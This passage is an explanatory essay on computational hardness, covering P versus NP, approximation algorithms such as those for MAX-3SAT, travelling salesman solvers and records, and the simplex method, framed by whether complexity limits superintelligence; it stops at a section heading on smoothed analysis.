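# How approximate methods solve computationally hard problems, and what this implies for superintelligence

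## What it means for a problem to be computationally hard

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Many practical problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route or the cheapest airline schedule, are NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most experts believe that none exists. Delivery firms and airlines still find good routes and schedules every day, because NP-hardness doesn't rule out quickly finding good solutions to many of the cases that arise in practice.

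Computational hardness matters to arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers think complexity limits what such a system could achieve. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes this view and argues against it. Whether there is a limit, and where it lies, depends on what the hardness results mean.

### Running time and how it grows

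In this field, a problem is a general task, such as "find the shortest round trip through a list of cities". An instance is one particular input, such as a specific list of cities. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving the problem, and its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes. Theorists write running time as a function of n, the size of the instance (here, the number of cities), because they care most about scaling, which is how running time grows with n.

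Running time is polynomial if it stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, where each extra city or variable doubles the running time.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At n = 10, n³ and 2ⁿ are nearly equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. At n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second takes a thousandth of a second for n³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. If the computer were a thousand times faster, a method that takes n³ steps could handle instances ten times as large in the same time, but a method that takes 2ⁿ steps could handle only about ten more items.

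A method can take far longer on one instance than on another of the same size. Roughgarden's *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* points out that insertion sort, a simple way to order a list, takes roughly n steps on a list of n items that is already sorted, but roughly n² in general. Theorists usually record only how many steps a method takes in the worst case, meaning the instance of a given size on which it does worst. Nearly all the classic hardness results concern the worst case.

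### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every instance. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "fast", though an algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would also qualify and would be too slow to use. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Strictly, both classes contain only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial" rather than "not polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP.

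Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Meta wants to find a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group in an instant by looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. But the number of possible groups of 300 among three billion users has more than 2,200 digits, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find a clique than trying them all.

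A reduction links clique problems to logic puzzles. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that converts any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone who could solve B quickly could also solve A quickly, so B is at least as hard as A.

In 3-SAT, each variable can be true or false. An instance is a list of three-term clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. A list of clauses can be converted into a friendship network with one person for each term in each clause. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and their terms do not contradict each other, as x and not-x would. With 100 clauses, the network has 300 people. If some assignment satisfies every clause, choosing one true term from each gives 100 people who are all friends with one another. Conversely,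 any clique of 100 mutual friends must include one person from each clause, and their terms never contradict each other, so making those terms true satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding cliques would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, reduces to satisfiability. They did this essentially by writing out the run of a solution-checking program as one long logical formula. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them in the worst case. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. They all reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none do. The P versus NP question is whether they do.

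### What a hardness result depends on

Roughgarden notes that if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved, every algorithm for an NP-hard problem either gives a wrong answer or takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. This limit applies only to algorithms that must solve every instance exactly, however large the instance. It may not apply when one of these requirements can be relaxed.

The demand that an algorithm work on every instance is often the easiest to give up. Clustering, or sorting data points into natural groups, is NP-hard in almost every standard formulation, yet simple programs regularly find the intuitively correct groups in real data. Roughgarden's lecture notes *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2017) challenge theorists to prove that clustering "is hard only when it doesn't matter", since nobody cares how well an algorithm groups points that have no real groups. Theorists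 have proved part of this claim. Yonatan Bilu and Nathan Linial proposed calling an instance stable if the best solution stays the same even when each distance is stretched by its own factor, up to some limit. For several standard clustering problems, later researchers found polynomial-time algorithms that return the exact best grouping whenever the instance is stable for factors of up to two. It is less clear how many real data sets are that stable.

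Worst-case hardness is thus a different thing from average-case hardness, which is difficulty on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution matters enormously, and cliques show why. Imagine a network of a million people in which each pair are friends with probability one half, and then hide in it a group of 10,000 who are all friends. An ordinary member has about 500,000 friends, give or take 500 or so. Someone in the hidden group has about 505,000. Ranking everyone by number of friends and taking the top 10,000 will almost certainly recover the group, although finding cliques is NP-hard. Shrink the hidden group to 100 and each member gains only about 50 friends, which vanish in the noise, and the trick fails. (In smoothed analysis, a compromise between the two approaches, theorists add a little random noise to worst-case instances.)

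Cryptographers need problems that are hard on average. A proof that the underlying problem is NP-hard would not be enough, because the cipher could still be easy to break for all but one key in a billion. Cryptographers also have good reason to worry about the worst case, because attackers look for it. Outside cryptography, Roughgarden calls it "rather paranoid" to assume that nature picks the input most damaging to one's algorithm.

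Accepting an approximate answer can save a huge amount of work, since closing the last fraction of a percent often takes the most computation. A dispatcher has little reason to reject a route that is 1% longer than the shortest possible one. How close a fast algorithm is guaranteed to get to the best answer varies from problem to problem, and for some problems, even finding an answer guaranteed to be within a certain margin of the best is NP-hard.

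NP-hardness concerns what happens as the input size, n, goes to infinity, so it doesn't establish that a problem is hard at the sizes people need to solve. Sudoku generalised to ever larger grids is NP-complete, but a laptop solves the 81-square newspaper version in a fraction of a second. Even an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially can be fast enough at practical sizes. One that takes 1.01ⁿ steps needs fewer steps than one that takes n³ until n passes about 2,300. At n = 1,000, it needs about 21,000 steps, compared with a billion. By n = 10,000 the exponential method is impractical, but not every user has an instance that large.

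*Complexity no Bar to AI* describes other ways around a hardness result. One is to use a specialized method instead of a general one. Sorting n items by comparing pairs requires on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, a limit proved without any assumption about P and NP. But a program written for whole numbers of modest length can sort them digit by digit in time proportional to n. Another way is to change the problem. Warehouse owners, for example, paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that their robots don't need to be good at navigating.

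Most hardness results are conditional, and some rest on conjectures stronger than P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that AI had refuted one of these, the exponential time hypothesis, in October 2026. P ≠ NP is still an open conjecture.

### Heuristics, approximation algorithms and MAX-3SAT

People who accept an inexact answer use either heuristics or approximation algorithms. A heuristic usually does well but lacks a useful guarantee of speed, quality or both. An approximation algorithm is a fast method proved to come within a stated factor of the best answer on every instance, and that factor is called its approximation ratio. If an algorithm for finding the shortest round trip has a ratio of 1.5, its route is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

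MAX-3SAT illustrates both such a guarantee and the limits of guarantees. In this version of 3-SAT, each clause has three different variables, and the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, even if some remain unsatisfied. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, because the answer would reveal whether all the clauses can be satisfied together.

Suppose we set each variable to true or false by flipping a coin. The clause "x or not-y or z" fails only if x is false, y is true and z is false, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Each clause therefore holds with probability 7/8, so the expected number satisfied out of m clauses is 7m/8. This is true even when clauses share variables, because expected values add whether or not the clauses are independent.

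Random assignment satisfies 7m/8 clauses on average, but an algorithm can guarantee at least that many by setting the variables one at a time. Before setting a variable x, it computes the expected number of satisfied clauses if x is true and if x is false, assuming coin flips decide all the variables still unset. This is easy to compute because a clause that already contains a true term counts as 1, and a clause with no true term and j unset variables counts as 1 − 1/2ʲ. The two results average to the current expectation, so at least one of them is no lower, and the algorithm gives x the corresponding value. The expectation therefore never falls from its initial value of 7m/8. Once every variable is set, the expectation equals the number of satisfied clauses, which must be at least 7m/8. Since no assignment can satisfy more than m clauses, this is an approximation algorithm with a ratio of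 7/8.

For some formulas, no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses. Three variables, for example, allow eight clauses with different patterns of "not", and every assignment breaks exactly one of them. Other formulas can be fully satisfied, but in 1997 Johan Håstad proved that even for these, guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard. A fast algorithm that always satisfied 88% of the clauses in such formulas, where the coin-flip method gets 87.5%, would therefore prove that P = NP.

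Håstad built on the PCP theorem ("probabilistically checkable proofs"), which several groups of researchers established in the early 1990s. Under that theorem, anyone with a solution to an NP problem can rewrite it as a proof that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and any purported proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. Each possible check is a constraint on a few bits. If the original instance has a solution, some assignment of the bits satisfies every constraint, and if it has none, no assignment satisfies more than a certain fraction of them. Telling these two cases apart is as hard as the original problem.

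Some problems are easier to approximate than MAX-3SAT, and others are harder. In the knapsack problem, where one packs the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, fast algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best answer, such as 1%. In the clique problem, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a clique even a hundredth the size of the largest one unless P = NP. The Unique Games theorem, which was a conjecture until this year (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*), establishes the limit of approximation for a large family of other problems.

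These limits all concern the worst case, and heuristics can do better on typical instances. A common heuristic for MAX-3SAT starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time until no flip would satisfy more clauses. The best possible guarantee for this method is that it satisfies three quarters of the clauses, which is less than the seven eighths a random assignment satisfies on average. On typical formulas, though, it ends up well above seven eighths. Ranking methods by their proven guarantees may therefore give a very different order from ranking them by performance.

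### Whether P equals NP

P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote about it on 3 December 2026. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity that if they were equal, some algorithm could find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack, though he admits this is not a proof. Proving that they differ means showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network. Gasarch notes that no argument can settle the question if it works equally well whatever oracle a computer has access to. An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers certain questions in a single step, and P equals NP with some oracles but not with others.

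The closest anyone has come so far to proving P ≠ NP was on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that concerns computations that only add and multiply. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that the result does not carry over to P ≠ NP because ordinary computation may be much more powerful than the algebraic kind. A fast randomised test can tell whether such an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the matching question is NP-complete even for very shallow logic circuits.

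Experts disagree about how far off a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime, from a person or a machine, and compares pointing language models at the problem to cavemen cooperating to reach the moon. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. It had been 97% before the exponential time hypothesis fell and 95% afterward. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt a proof was "not far". A reader of Fortnow's post made the fair objection that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. After the autumn of 2026, confident forecasts that AI cannot prove a given theorem look risky.

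Proving whether P equals NP might change little in practice. P could equal NP through a galactic algorithm, which is faster in theory but only on inputs too large to occur. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice. If P and NP differ, the heuristics that work today will still work. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that there are fewer and fewer real-world problems that still need P = NP. He asks readers what they would use P = NP for, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

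## The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list exactly once. The cities may stand for delivery addresses, holes a machine must drill in a circuit board, or stars astronomers want to photograph in one night. The problem is NP-hard, but people have been writing good programs for it since the 1950s. Few other problems show so clearly the gap between what theorists can guarantee and what programs achieve.

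### The cost of a guaranteed exact answer

There are (n − 1)!/2 different round trips through n cities, or about 3 × 10⁶² for 50 cities. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published an exact method that takes far less computation than checking every trip. Suppose a salesman leaves Paris, visits Lyon and Nice in some order, and arrives in Turin. The order of Lyon and Nice doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so the method keeps only the shorter order.

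The method, usually called Held-Karp, fixes a starting city. For every set S of other cities and every city j in S, it records C(S, j), the length of the shortest path that begins at the start, passes through all of S and ends at j. If S contains only j, this is just the distance from the start. For larger sets,

C(S, j) = the minimum, over every other city i in S, of C(S without j, i) + d(i, j),

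where d(i, j) is the distance from i to j. Once S contains all the other cities, the method adds the trip home from each possible j and takes the smallest total. There are about 2ⁿ sets, up to n choices of j and up to n choices of i, which gives the running time of about n² × 2ⁿ that Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set*, cite.

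For 50 cities, that is 2,500 × 1.13 × 10¹⁵, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 90 years and enough memory to store more than 10¹⁶ numbers. For 85,900 cities, the number of steps has 25,869 digits.

Nobody has a faster exact method for the worst case, as Andoni, Dallant, Kozma and colleagues noted in July in *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (2026). The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October did not speed this problem up. *Breaking the 2^n barrier for directed hamiltonicity* (2026) concerns an easier question, whether a network of one-way streets contains any round trip through all its cities. A theorem of Jerrum and Snir, recalled in *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time* (2026), partly explains the barrier. It shows that any method that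 only adds distances and takes minima, in a sequence that does not depend on the distances, needs a number of additions that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ. The theorem does not apply to programs that look at the distances before choosing their next step, as all the practical solvers do.

### Finding a good tour

The simplest useful heuristic, 2-opt, starts with any tour and tries to shorten it. It removes two links, which leaves two separate paths, and rejoins them in the only other way that makes a single round trip. If the new tour is shorter, 2-opt keeps it. It stops when replacing any pair of links this way would not shorten the tour.

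Take six cities in two rows. A, B and C lie along the bottom, 3 km apart, and F, E and D lie 4 km directly above them. Diagonals between neighbouring columns are 5 km long. Starting from a bad tour, two exchanges are enough:

| Tour | Links removed | Links added | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–E–C–D–B–F–A | | | 28 km |
| A–B–D–C–E–F–A | AE and BF (10 km) | AB and EF (6 km) | 24 km |
| A–B–C–D–E–F–A | BD and CE (10 km) | BC and DE (6 km) | 20 km |

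On large instances, 2-opt usually gets stuck at a tour that no single exchange can shorten, although a more complex rearrangement could. In the 1990s, David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch tested a good version of 2-opt on random points in the plane and found that its tours were about 5% longer than a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour.

Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan's 1973 method makes longer rearrangements without trying them all. It removes one link, leaving two loose ends, and joins one of them to a nearby city by a shorter link. That city now has three links, so the method removes one of its old ones, which creates a new loose end, and repeats the process. At each stage it records the length of the tour it would get by joining the loose ends. It continues only while the links removed so far are longer in total than the links added, then returns to the shortest tour it recorded. One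 move can therefore replace dozens of links and pass through tours worse than the one it started from. Johnson and McGeoch measured an excess of about 2% for this method.

Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, wrote LKH, the version that most researchers now compare their own methods against. Its basic step exchanges up to five links at once. To keep the number of possibilities manageable, it considers only about five candidate links at each city. It ranks each link by how much longer the shortest tree-like network joining all the cities would become if it had to include that link. This is a much better predictor of whether the best tour uses the link than the link's own length.

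The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* shows how well LKH can work. In December 2024 the Waterloo team sent Helsgaun the travel data for 81,998 bars in South Korea. Within an hour Helsgaun had a tour that was later shown to be 0.09% longer than the shortest possible one. The next day Helsgaun merged 47 LKH tours and found a tour of the shortest possible length, but it took months to prove that no shorter tour existed.

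### Proving that a tour is nearly the shortest

In the six-city example, a short calculation proves that the last tour in the table, at 20 km, is optimal. Every tour uses two links at each city. The two shortest links total 7 km at each of the four corner cities and 6 km at each of B and E, which makes 40 km over all six cities. Adding the links city by city counts each link of a tour twice, so no tour can be shorter than 20 km.

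Larger instances need a better lower bound, which comes from a linear program. Each link receives a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it and 0 that it doesn't. The program minimises the total length of the links, each weighted by its value, subject to constraints on weighted sums of the values. Every tour satisfies these constraints, so the minimum cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour.

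The first rule is that the values of the links at each city sum to two. This rule alone gives a weak bound. If two triangles of cities with 1 km sides are 100 km apart, it allows two separate loops with a total length of 6 km. The second rule, the subtour inequality, is that for any group of cities that leaves some out, the values of the links leaving the group sum to at least two. This raises the bound in the example above 200 km. With 50 cities there are about half a quadrillion such groups, too many to write down, so a solver starts without the subtour inequalities, finds the minimum, looks for groups that violate them, adds the inequalities for those groups and solves again.

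Even then, many links may have fractional values such as one half. The solver looks for a cutting plane, an inequality that all tours satisfy but the current fractional answer violates. Adding each one can raise the lower bound. When new cutting planes no longer raise it much, the solver splits the problem in two, for example into tours that use the link from Seoul to Incheon and tours that don't, and works on each half separately. It can discard any half whose lower bound exceeds the length of a tour it already has, which is one reason it helps to start with a good LKH tour. This combination of splitting and cutting is called branch and cut. Concorde, by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook, is the best-known program that applies it to the travelling salesman problem.

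A solver that stops early still has a tour and a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. The difference between the tour's length and this bound, usually given as a percentage, is the optimality gap.

### The records

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a 49-city instance in 1954 by adding such inequalities, and by 1980 the record was 318 cities, according to a history on the University of Waterloo site. In 2001 Concorde's creators solved an instance with 15,112 German cities. The University of Waterloo's *Solution of a 15,112-city TSP* gives the total computer time as 22.6 years across 110 processors.

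The largest instance that anyone has solved exactly has 85,900 points and came from a chip design at Bell Laboratories. Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006, as the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* records, using about 136 years of processor time. Since then the Waterloo team has worked mainly on road maps:

| Year | Stops | Number | Subproblems after splitting | Processor time | Elapsed time |
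|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | US historic sites | 49,603 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 2018 | UK pubs | 49,687 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 2021 | Dutch monuments | 57,912 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
| 2024 | Japanese stores | 40,426 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 2025 | South Korean bars | 81,998 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

The Korean instance needed remarkably few subproblems. The team tested 16 ways of making each split and spent longer strengthening the bound on each part. According to the University of Waterloo page, the low number may have been luck, since nobody has the computing time to run enough repeat trials to rule that out. People also steered the largest computations by hand, deciding when to cut and when to split. Smaller instances don't need this supervision. For a tour of 13,571 Japanese 7-Eleven shops, the University of Waterloo team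 could start Concorde with its default settings and wait.

The World Tour is much larger, with 1,904,711 populated places and a few Antarctic research bases, and nobody has solved it exactly. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists the best known tour at 7,515,755,912 metres. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025 with GA-EAX, a program that keeps a population of tours and creates new ones by combining links from two parents. Nagata started from a population that included Helsgaun's 2021 record and improved on that record by 44 metres. Concorde's lower bound is 7,512,218,268 metres, so the tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour, or about 3,500 km in 7.5 million. The bound dates from 2007, and a good part of the gap probably exists because the bound is lower than the length of the shortest tour. The record of June 2003 was already within 0.083% of that bound.

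*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Ramez Naam, who thinks complexity will hold AI back, as calling the travelling salesman problem exponential, "at least to find an exact solution". But exact solutions have been found for maps with tens of thousands of stops.

### What approximation algorithms guarantee

If the distances can be any numbers, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest one unless P = NP (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026, *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*). Deciding whether a road network contains a round trip that visits each of its n cities exactly once is NP-complete. Give every existing road a length of 1 and every missing road a length of a million times n. The shortest tour then has length n if the round trip exists and more than a million times n if it doesn't, so a fast algorithm that always came within a factor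 of a million could determine whether the round trip exists.

Real distances usually obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going straight from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. Theorists call such instances metric. For these, Nicos Christofides and, independently, Anatoliy Serdyukov found a 3/2-approximation in the 1970s, and the proof is short:

1. Build the shortest network that joins all the cities. Removing one link from the best tour leaves a network that joins them all, so the shortest one is no longer than the best tour.
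2. Some cities have an odd number of links in this network, and there is always an even number of such cities. Pair them up with the shortest possible total of extra links. A version of the best tour that skips all the other cities contains two ways of pairing them, made of alternate links, so the cheaper pairing costs at most half the best tour.
3. Every city now has an even number of links, which makes it possible to walk along every link once and return to the start. Skip any city that the walk has already visited. By the triangle inequality, this never adds distance.

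The total is at most 1 + 1/2 times the best tour. This ratio stood for more than four decades. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, describe how Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan then lowered it by slightly more than 10⁻³⁶, and how a later team increased the saving to about 10⁻³⁴. For a trip as long as the World Tour, that lowers the guaranteed maximum by less than a billionth of the width of a proton. (The achievement was to show that 3/2 is not the limit.)

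For metric instances, it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour less than about 0.8% longer than the best one (a ratio below 123/122). No one knows where the true limit lies between 0.8% and 50%. A long-standing conjecture is that the best tour is never more than 4/3 as long as the bound from the degree and subtour rules. Gupta and colleagues proved a factor of 89/64, about 1.39, for the special case in which the distance between two cities is the number of roads on the shortest path between them, the first improvement on 7/5 in 14 years.

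The problem is easier still when the cities are points in a plane and distances are measured in straight lines. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found approximation schemes for this case, which come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour in polynomial time. Arora's scheme divides the map into squares within squares and allows the tour to cross each boundary only at a limited number of fixed points. If the squares are placed at random, the detours this causes are short on average. The algorithm finds the best tour of this restricted kind by solving the smallest squares first and combining their solutions into larger ones. The running time of Arora's original scheme includes a power of log n, where n is the number of cities, and the exponent grows as the permitted error shrinks. For an error of 1% the exponent is on the order of 100, so the scheme is impractical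 even for a thousand cities.

### Why solvers do better than the guarantees

Concorde's lower bound applies to a single instance, but it is as rigorous as an approximation ratio, which has to hold for every instance. LKH's solution to the World Tour is proven to be within 0.0471% of optimal, far closer than any general theorem guarantees. If LKH had done badly, the gap between its tour and the lower bound would have been large. Users of these solvers can therefore check how good a tour is once they have it, even though they had no guarantee beforehand that it would be good.

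Both halves of the method also work well on ordinary maps. Nearly all the links in a good tour join near neighbours, so local exchanges can repair a mistake in Portugal separately from one in Poland. The linear program's bound is usually tight. On random points in the plane, the bound from the degree and subtour rules alone is typically less than 1% below the length of the best tour, whereas the 4/3 conjecture would allow it to be 25% below. Christofides' algorithm also tends to do better than its guarantee, producing tours about 10% longer than the best rather than 50%.

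The hardness proofs use instances that look nothing like maps and that a delivery firm is unlikely to encounter. Liu and colleagues prove their result by translating a system of logical equations into a set of cities where every distance is 1 or 2. Each equation that an assignment of values violates adds one more link of length 2 to the tour. With help from the AI model GPT 5.6 in choosing the components, they raised the known hardness threshold for such instances from 0.187% to 0.190% above the best tour.

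Some instances are difficult even in the plane. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs families of instances in which a solver must add exponentially many subtour inequalities before the linear program, even when restricted to whole-number values, stops returning disconnected loops. Concorde's running time grows exponentially on these instances. The linear program's bound is very close to the length of the best tour in these cases, so a tight bound does not by itself make an instance easy to solve exactly.

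### Learned and AI-written heuristics

Since 2015 researchers have trained neural networks to construct tours, or to remove part of a tour and rebuild it. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these networks on 228 standard instances with up to 100,000 cities. LKH-3, the current version of LKH, averaged 0.02% to 0.03% above the best known tours, depending on its settings. The best learned solver that could handle all 228 instances averaged 1.71%. It came close to LKH-3 on instances with fewer than 1,000 cities, averaging 0.10%, but averaged 4.46% on those with more than 10,000. One learned method averaged 16.77%, worse than the 14.12% from inserting cities into the tour in random order. Ba and colleagues blame the networks' narrow training, which used only cities scattered evenly at random.

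LKH-3 won on the largest instances but took three to four hours, while the best learned solver took less than an hour. It also won in less time when *FrontierCO* (2025) compared fast settings on an instance with 1,002 cities. LKH-3 came within 0.70% of the best tour in 0.2 seconds, while three neural solvers took between 3 and 27 seconds and found tours between 0.82% and 17% longer than the best.

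Another approach is to have a language model write the solver. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four coding agents. The agents were given the source code of GA-EAX, the program behind the World Tour record, and rewrote it using 33 practice instances. The rewritten programs then ran for an hour each on 21 larger instances that the agents had not seen, with 21,215 to 47,608 cities. A control run used the original program with its population cut from 300 tours to 100.

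| Version of GA-EAX | Practice instances | Unseen instances |
|---|---|---|
| Original, population 300 | 0.371% | 2.241% |
| Original, population 100 | 0.022% | 0.0143% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.006% | 0.0144% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.005% | 0.0203% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.008% | 0.0511% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.003% | 0.0734% |

The figures are average distances above the best known tours. All four agents improved greatly on the original program, but on the unseen instances none did better than changing a single number. GPT-6 Astra's version was the best on the practice instances and the worst of the four on the unseen ones, mostly because of the two largest instances. Agents that had to write a solver from scratch did much worse than GA-EAX.

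The same agents did much better at a factory scheduling problem in which every job passes through a series of machines in the same order. They reduced an established heuristic's average excess on unseen instances from 2.05% to between 0.45% and 1.08%. GA-EAX with the smaller population was already within 0.015% of the best known tours, so it had left far less room for improvement than the scheduling heuristic.

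## Linear and integer programming

Concorde gets its lower bounds on tour length from linear programs. A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of variables, such as total profit, while keeping other weighted sums within fixed limits. ("Programming" here is an old word for planning.) Manufacturers, shipping companies and power suppliers solve linear programs to decide how to use limited resources. Often some of the variables must be whole numbers, because a company can't send half a lorry. A linear program with this extra requirement is called a mixed-integer program, or an integer program if the requirement applies to every variable.

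Integer programming is NP-hard, but linear programming is in P. The simplex method, the most popular way to solve linear programs, nevertheless takes exponential time in the worst case, and theorists have spent half a century trying to explain why users never seem to encounter that case.

### The simplex method

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) gives the example of a furniture company. In a version with two products, each armoire earns 3 units of profit and each bed earns 2. The company can make at most 50 items a month, and at most 20 of them can be armoires. With a armoires and b beds, the linear program is to

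maximise 3a + 2b, subject to a + b ≤ 50, a ≤ 20, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, each limit is a straight line, and the possible plans fill the region with corners at (0, 0), (20, 0), (20, 30) and (0, 50). The best profit always occurs at a corner, although other points may tie with it.

George Dantzig, then a mathematical adviser to the US Air Force, invented the simplex method in 1947. It moves along the edges of the region from corner to corner, increasing the profit each time. From (0, 0), where the profit is 0, adding armoires raises the profit faster than adding beds, so the method follows that edge to (20, 0), where the profit is 60. It then adds beds until it reaches (20, 30), where the profit is 120. The neighbouring corners earn only 60 and 100, so it stops. No other plan can earn more, because the region has no dents. If a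 better plan existed, the straight line to it from the current corner would stay inside the region and the profit would rise along it, so the profit would also rise along at least one of the corner's edges.

The answer is optimal because 3a + 2b equals 2(a + b) + a, which cannot exceed 2 × 50 + 20 = 120. The simplex method finds the multipliers for such a proof (here 2 and 1) as it solves the problem, so every answer comes with a proof that it is the best.

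With more variables, the region becomes a many-sided solid in higher dimensions. At each corner, the simplex method uses a pivot rule to choose which uphill edge to follow. If 50 variables can each range from 0 to 1, the region has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion, but the method normally visits very few of them. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that the number of steps in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Even so, the first linear program solved this way, with 77 variables and 9 constraints, took 120 person-days by hand in 1947 (Bixby, 2015, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*). Dantzig said in 1982 that the method's power still constantly surprised him (CWI, *Unlocking the mysteries of the Simplex algorithm*).

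### The Klee-Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method visits every corner. The version with two variables is to maximise y, where x lies between 0 and 1 and y lies between x/4 and 1 − x/4. The region is a slightly squashed square. Suppose the pivot rule always changes the first variable in the list that gives any improvement:

| Step | Corner (x, y) | Value of y |
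|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1/4) | 1/4 |
| 2 | (1, 3/4) | 3/4 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The simplex method takes three steps, although a single edge connects the start to the best corner. To add a third variable z, Klee and Minty squash a cube in the same way, with z between y/4 and 1 − y/4, and maximise z. The method follows the two-variable path along the bottom of the cube, moves up to the top and follows the path in reverse, taking seven steps in total. Each further variable doubles the number of corners, and the method still visits every one, so with d variables it takes 2ᵈ − 1 steps.

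A different pivot rule would solve this cube quickly, but Bach and Huiberts note that researchers have since found similarly slow cases for almost every major pivot rule. Some partly random rules take an expected number of steps that grows more slowly than exponentially even in the worst case, but nobody has found a rule that provably takes polynomial time on every linear program.

The exponential worst case is a weakness of the simplex method, not of linear programming itself. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time. It encloses the possible answers in a many-dimensional ellipsoid, cuts away the part that cannot contain the best answer, encloses the remainder in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that nobody has got satisfactory practical performance from it despite serious attempts.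 So the method with the polynomial guarantee was slower in practice than the simplex method, even though simplex has an exponential worst case. Interior-point methods, which Narendra Karmarkar introduced in 1984, combine a polynomial guarantee with good practical performance. They move through the middle of the region of possible answers instead of following its edges, and modern solvers offer them alongside the simplex method.

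### Smoothed analysis

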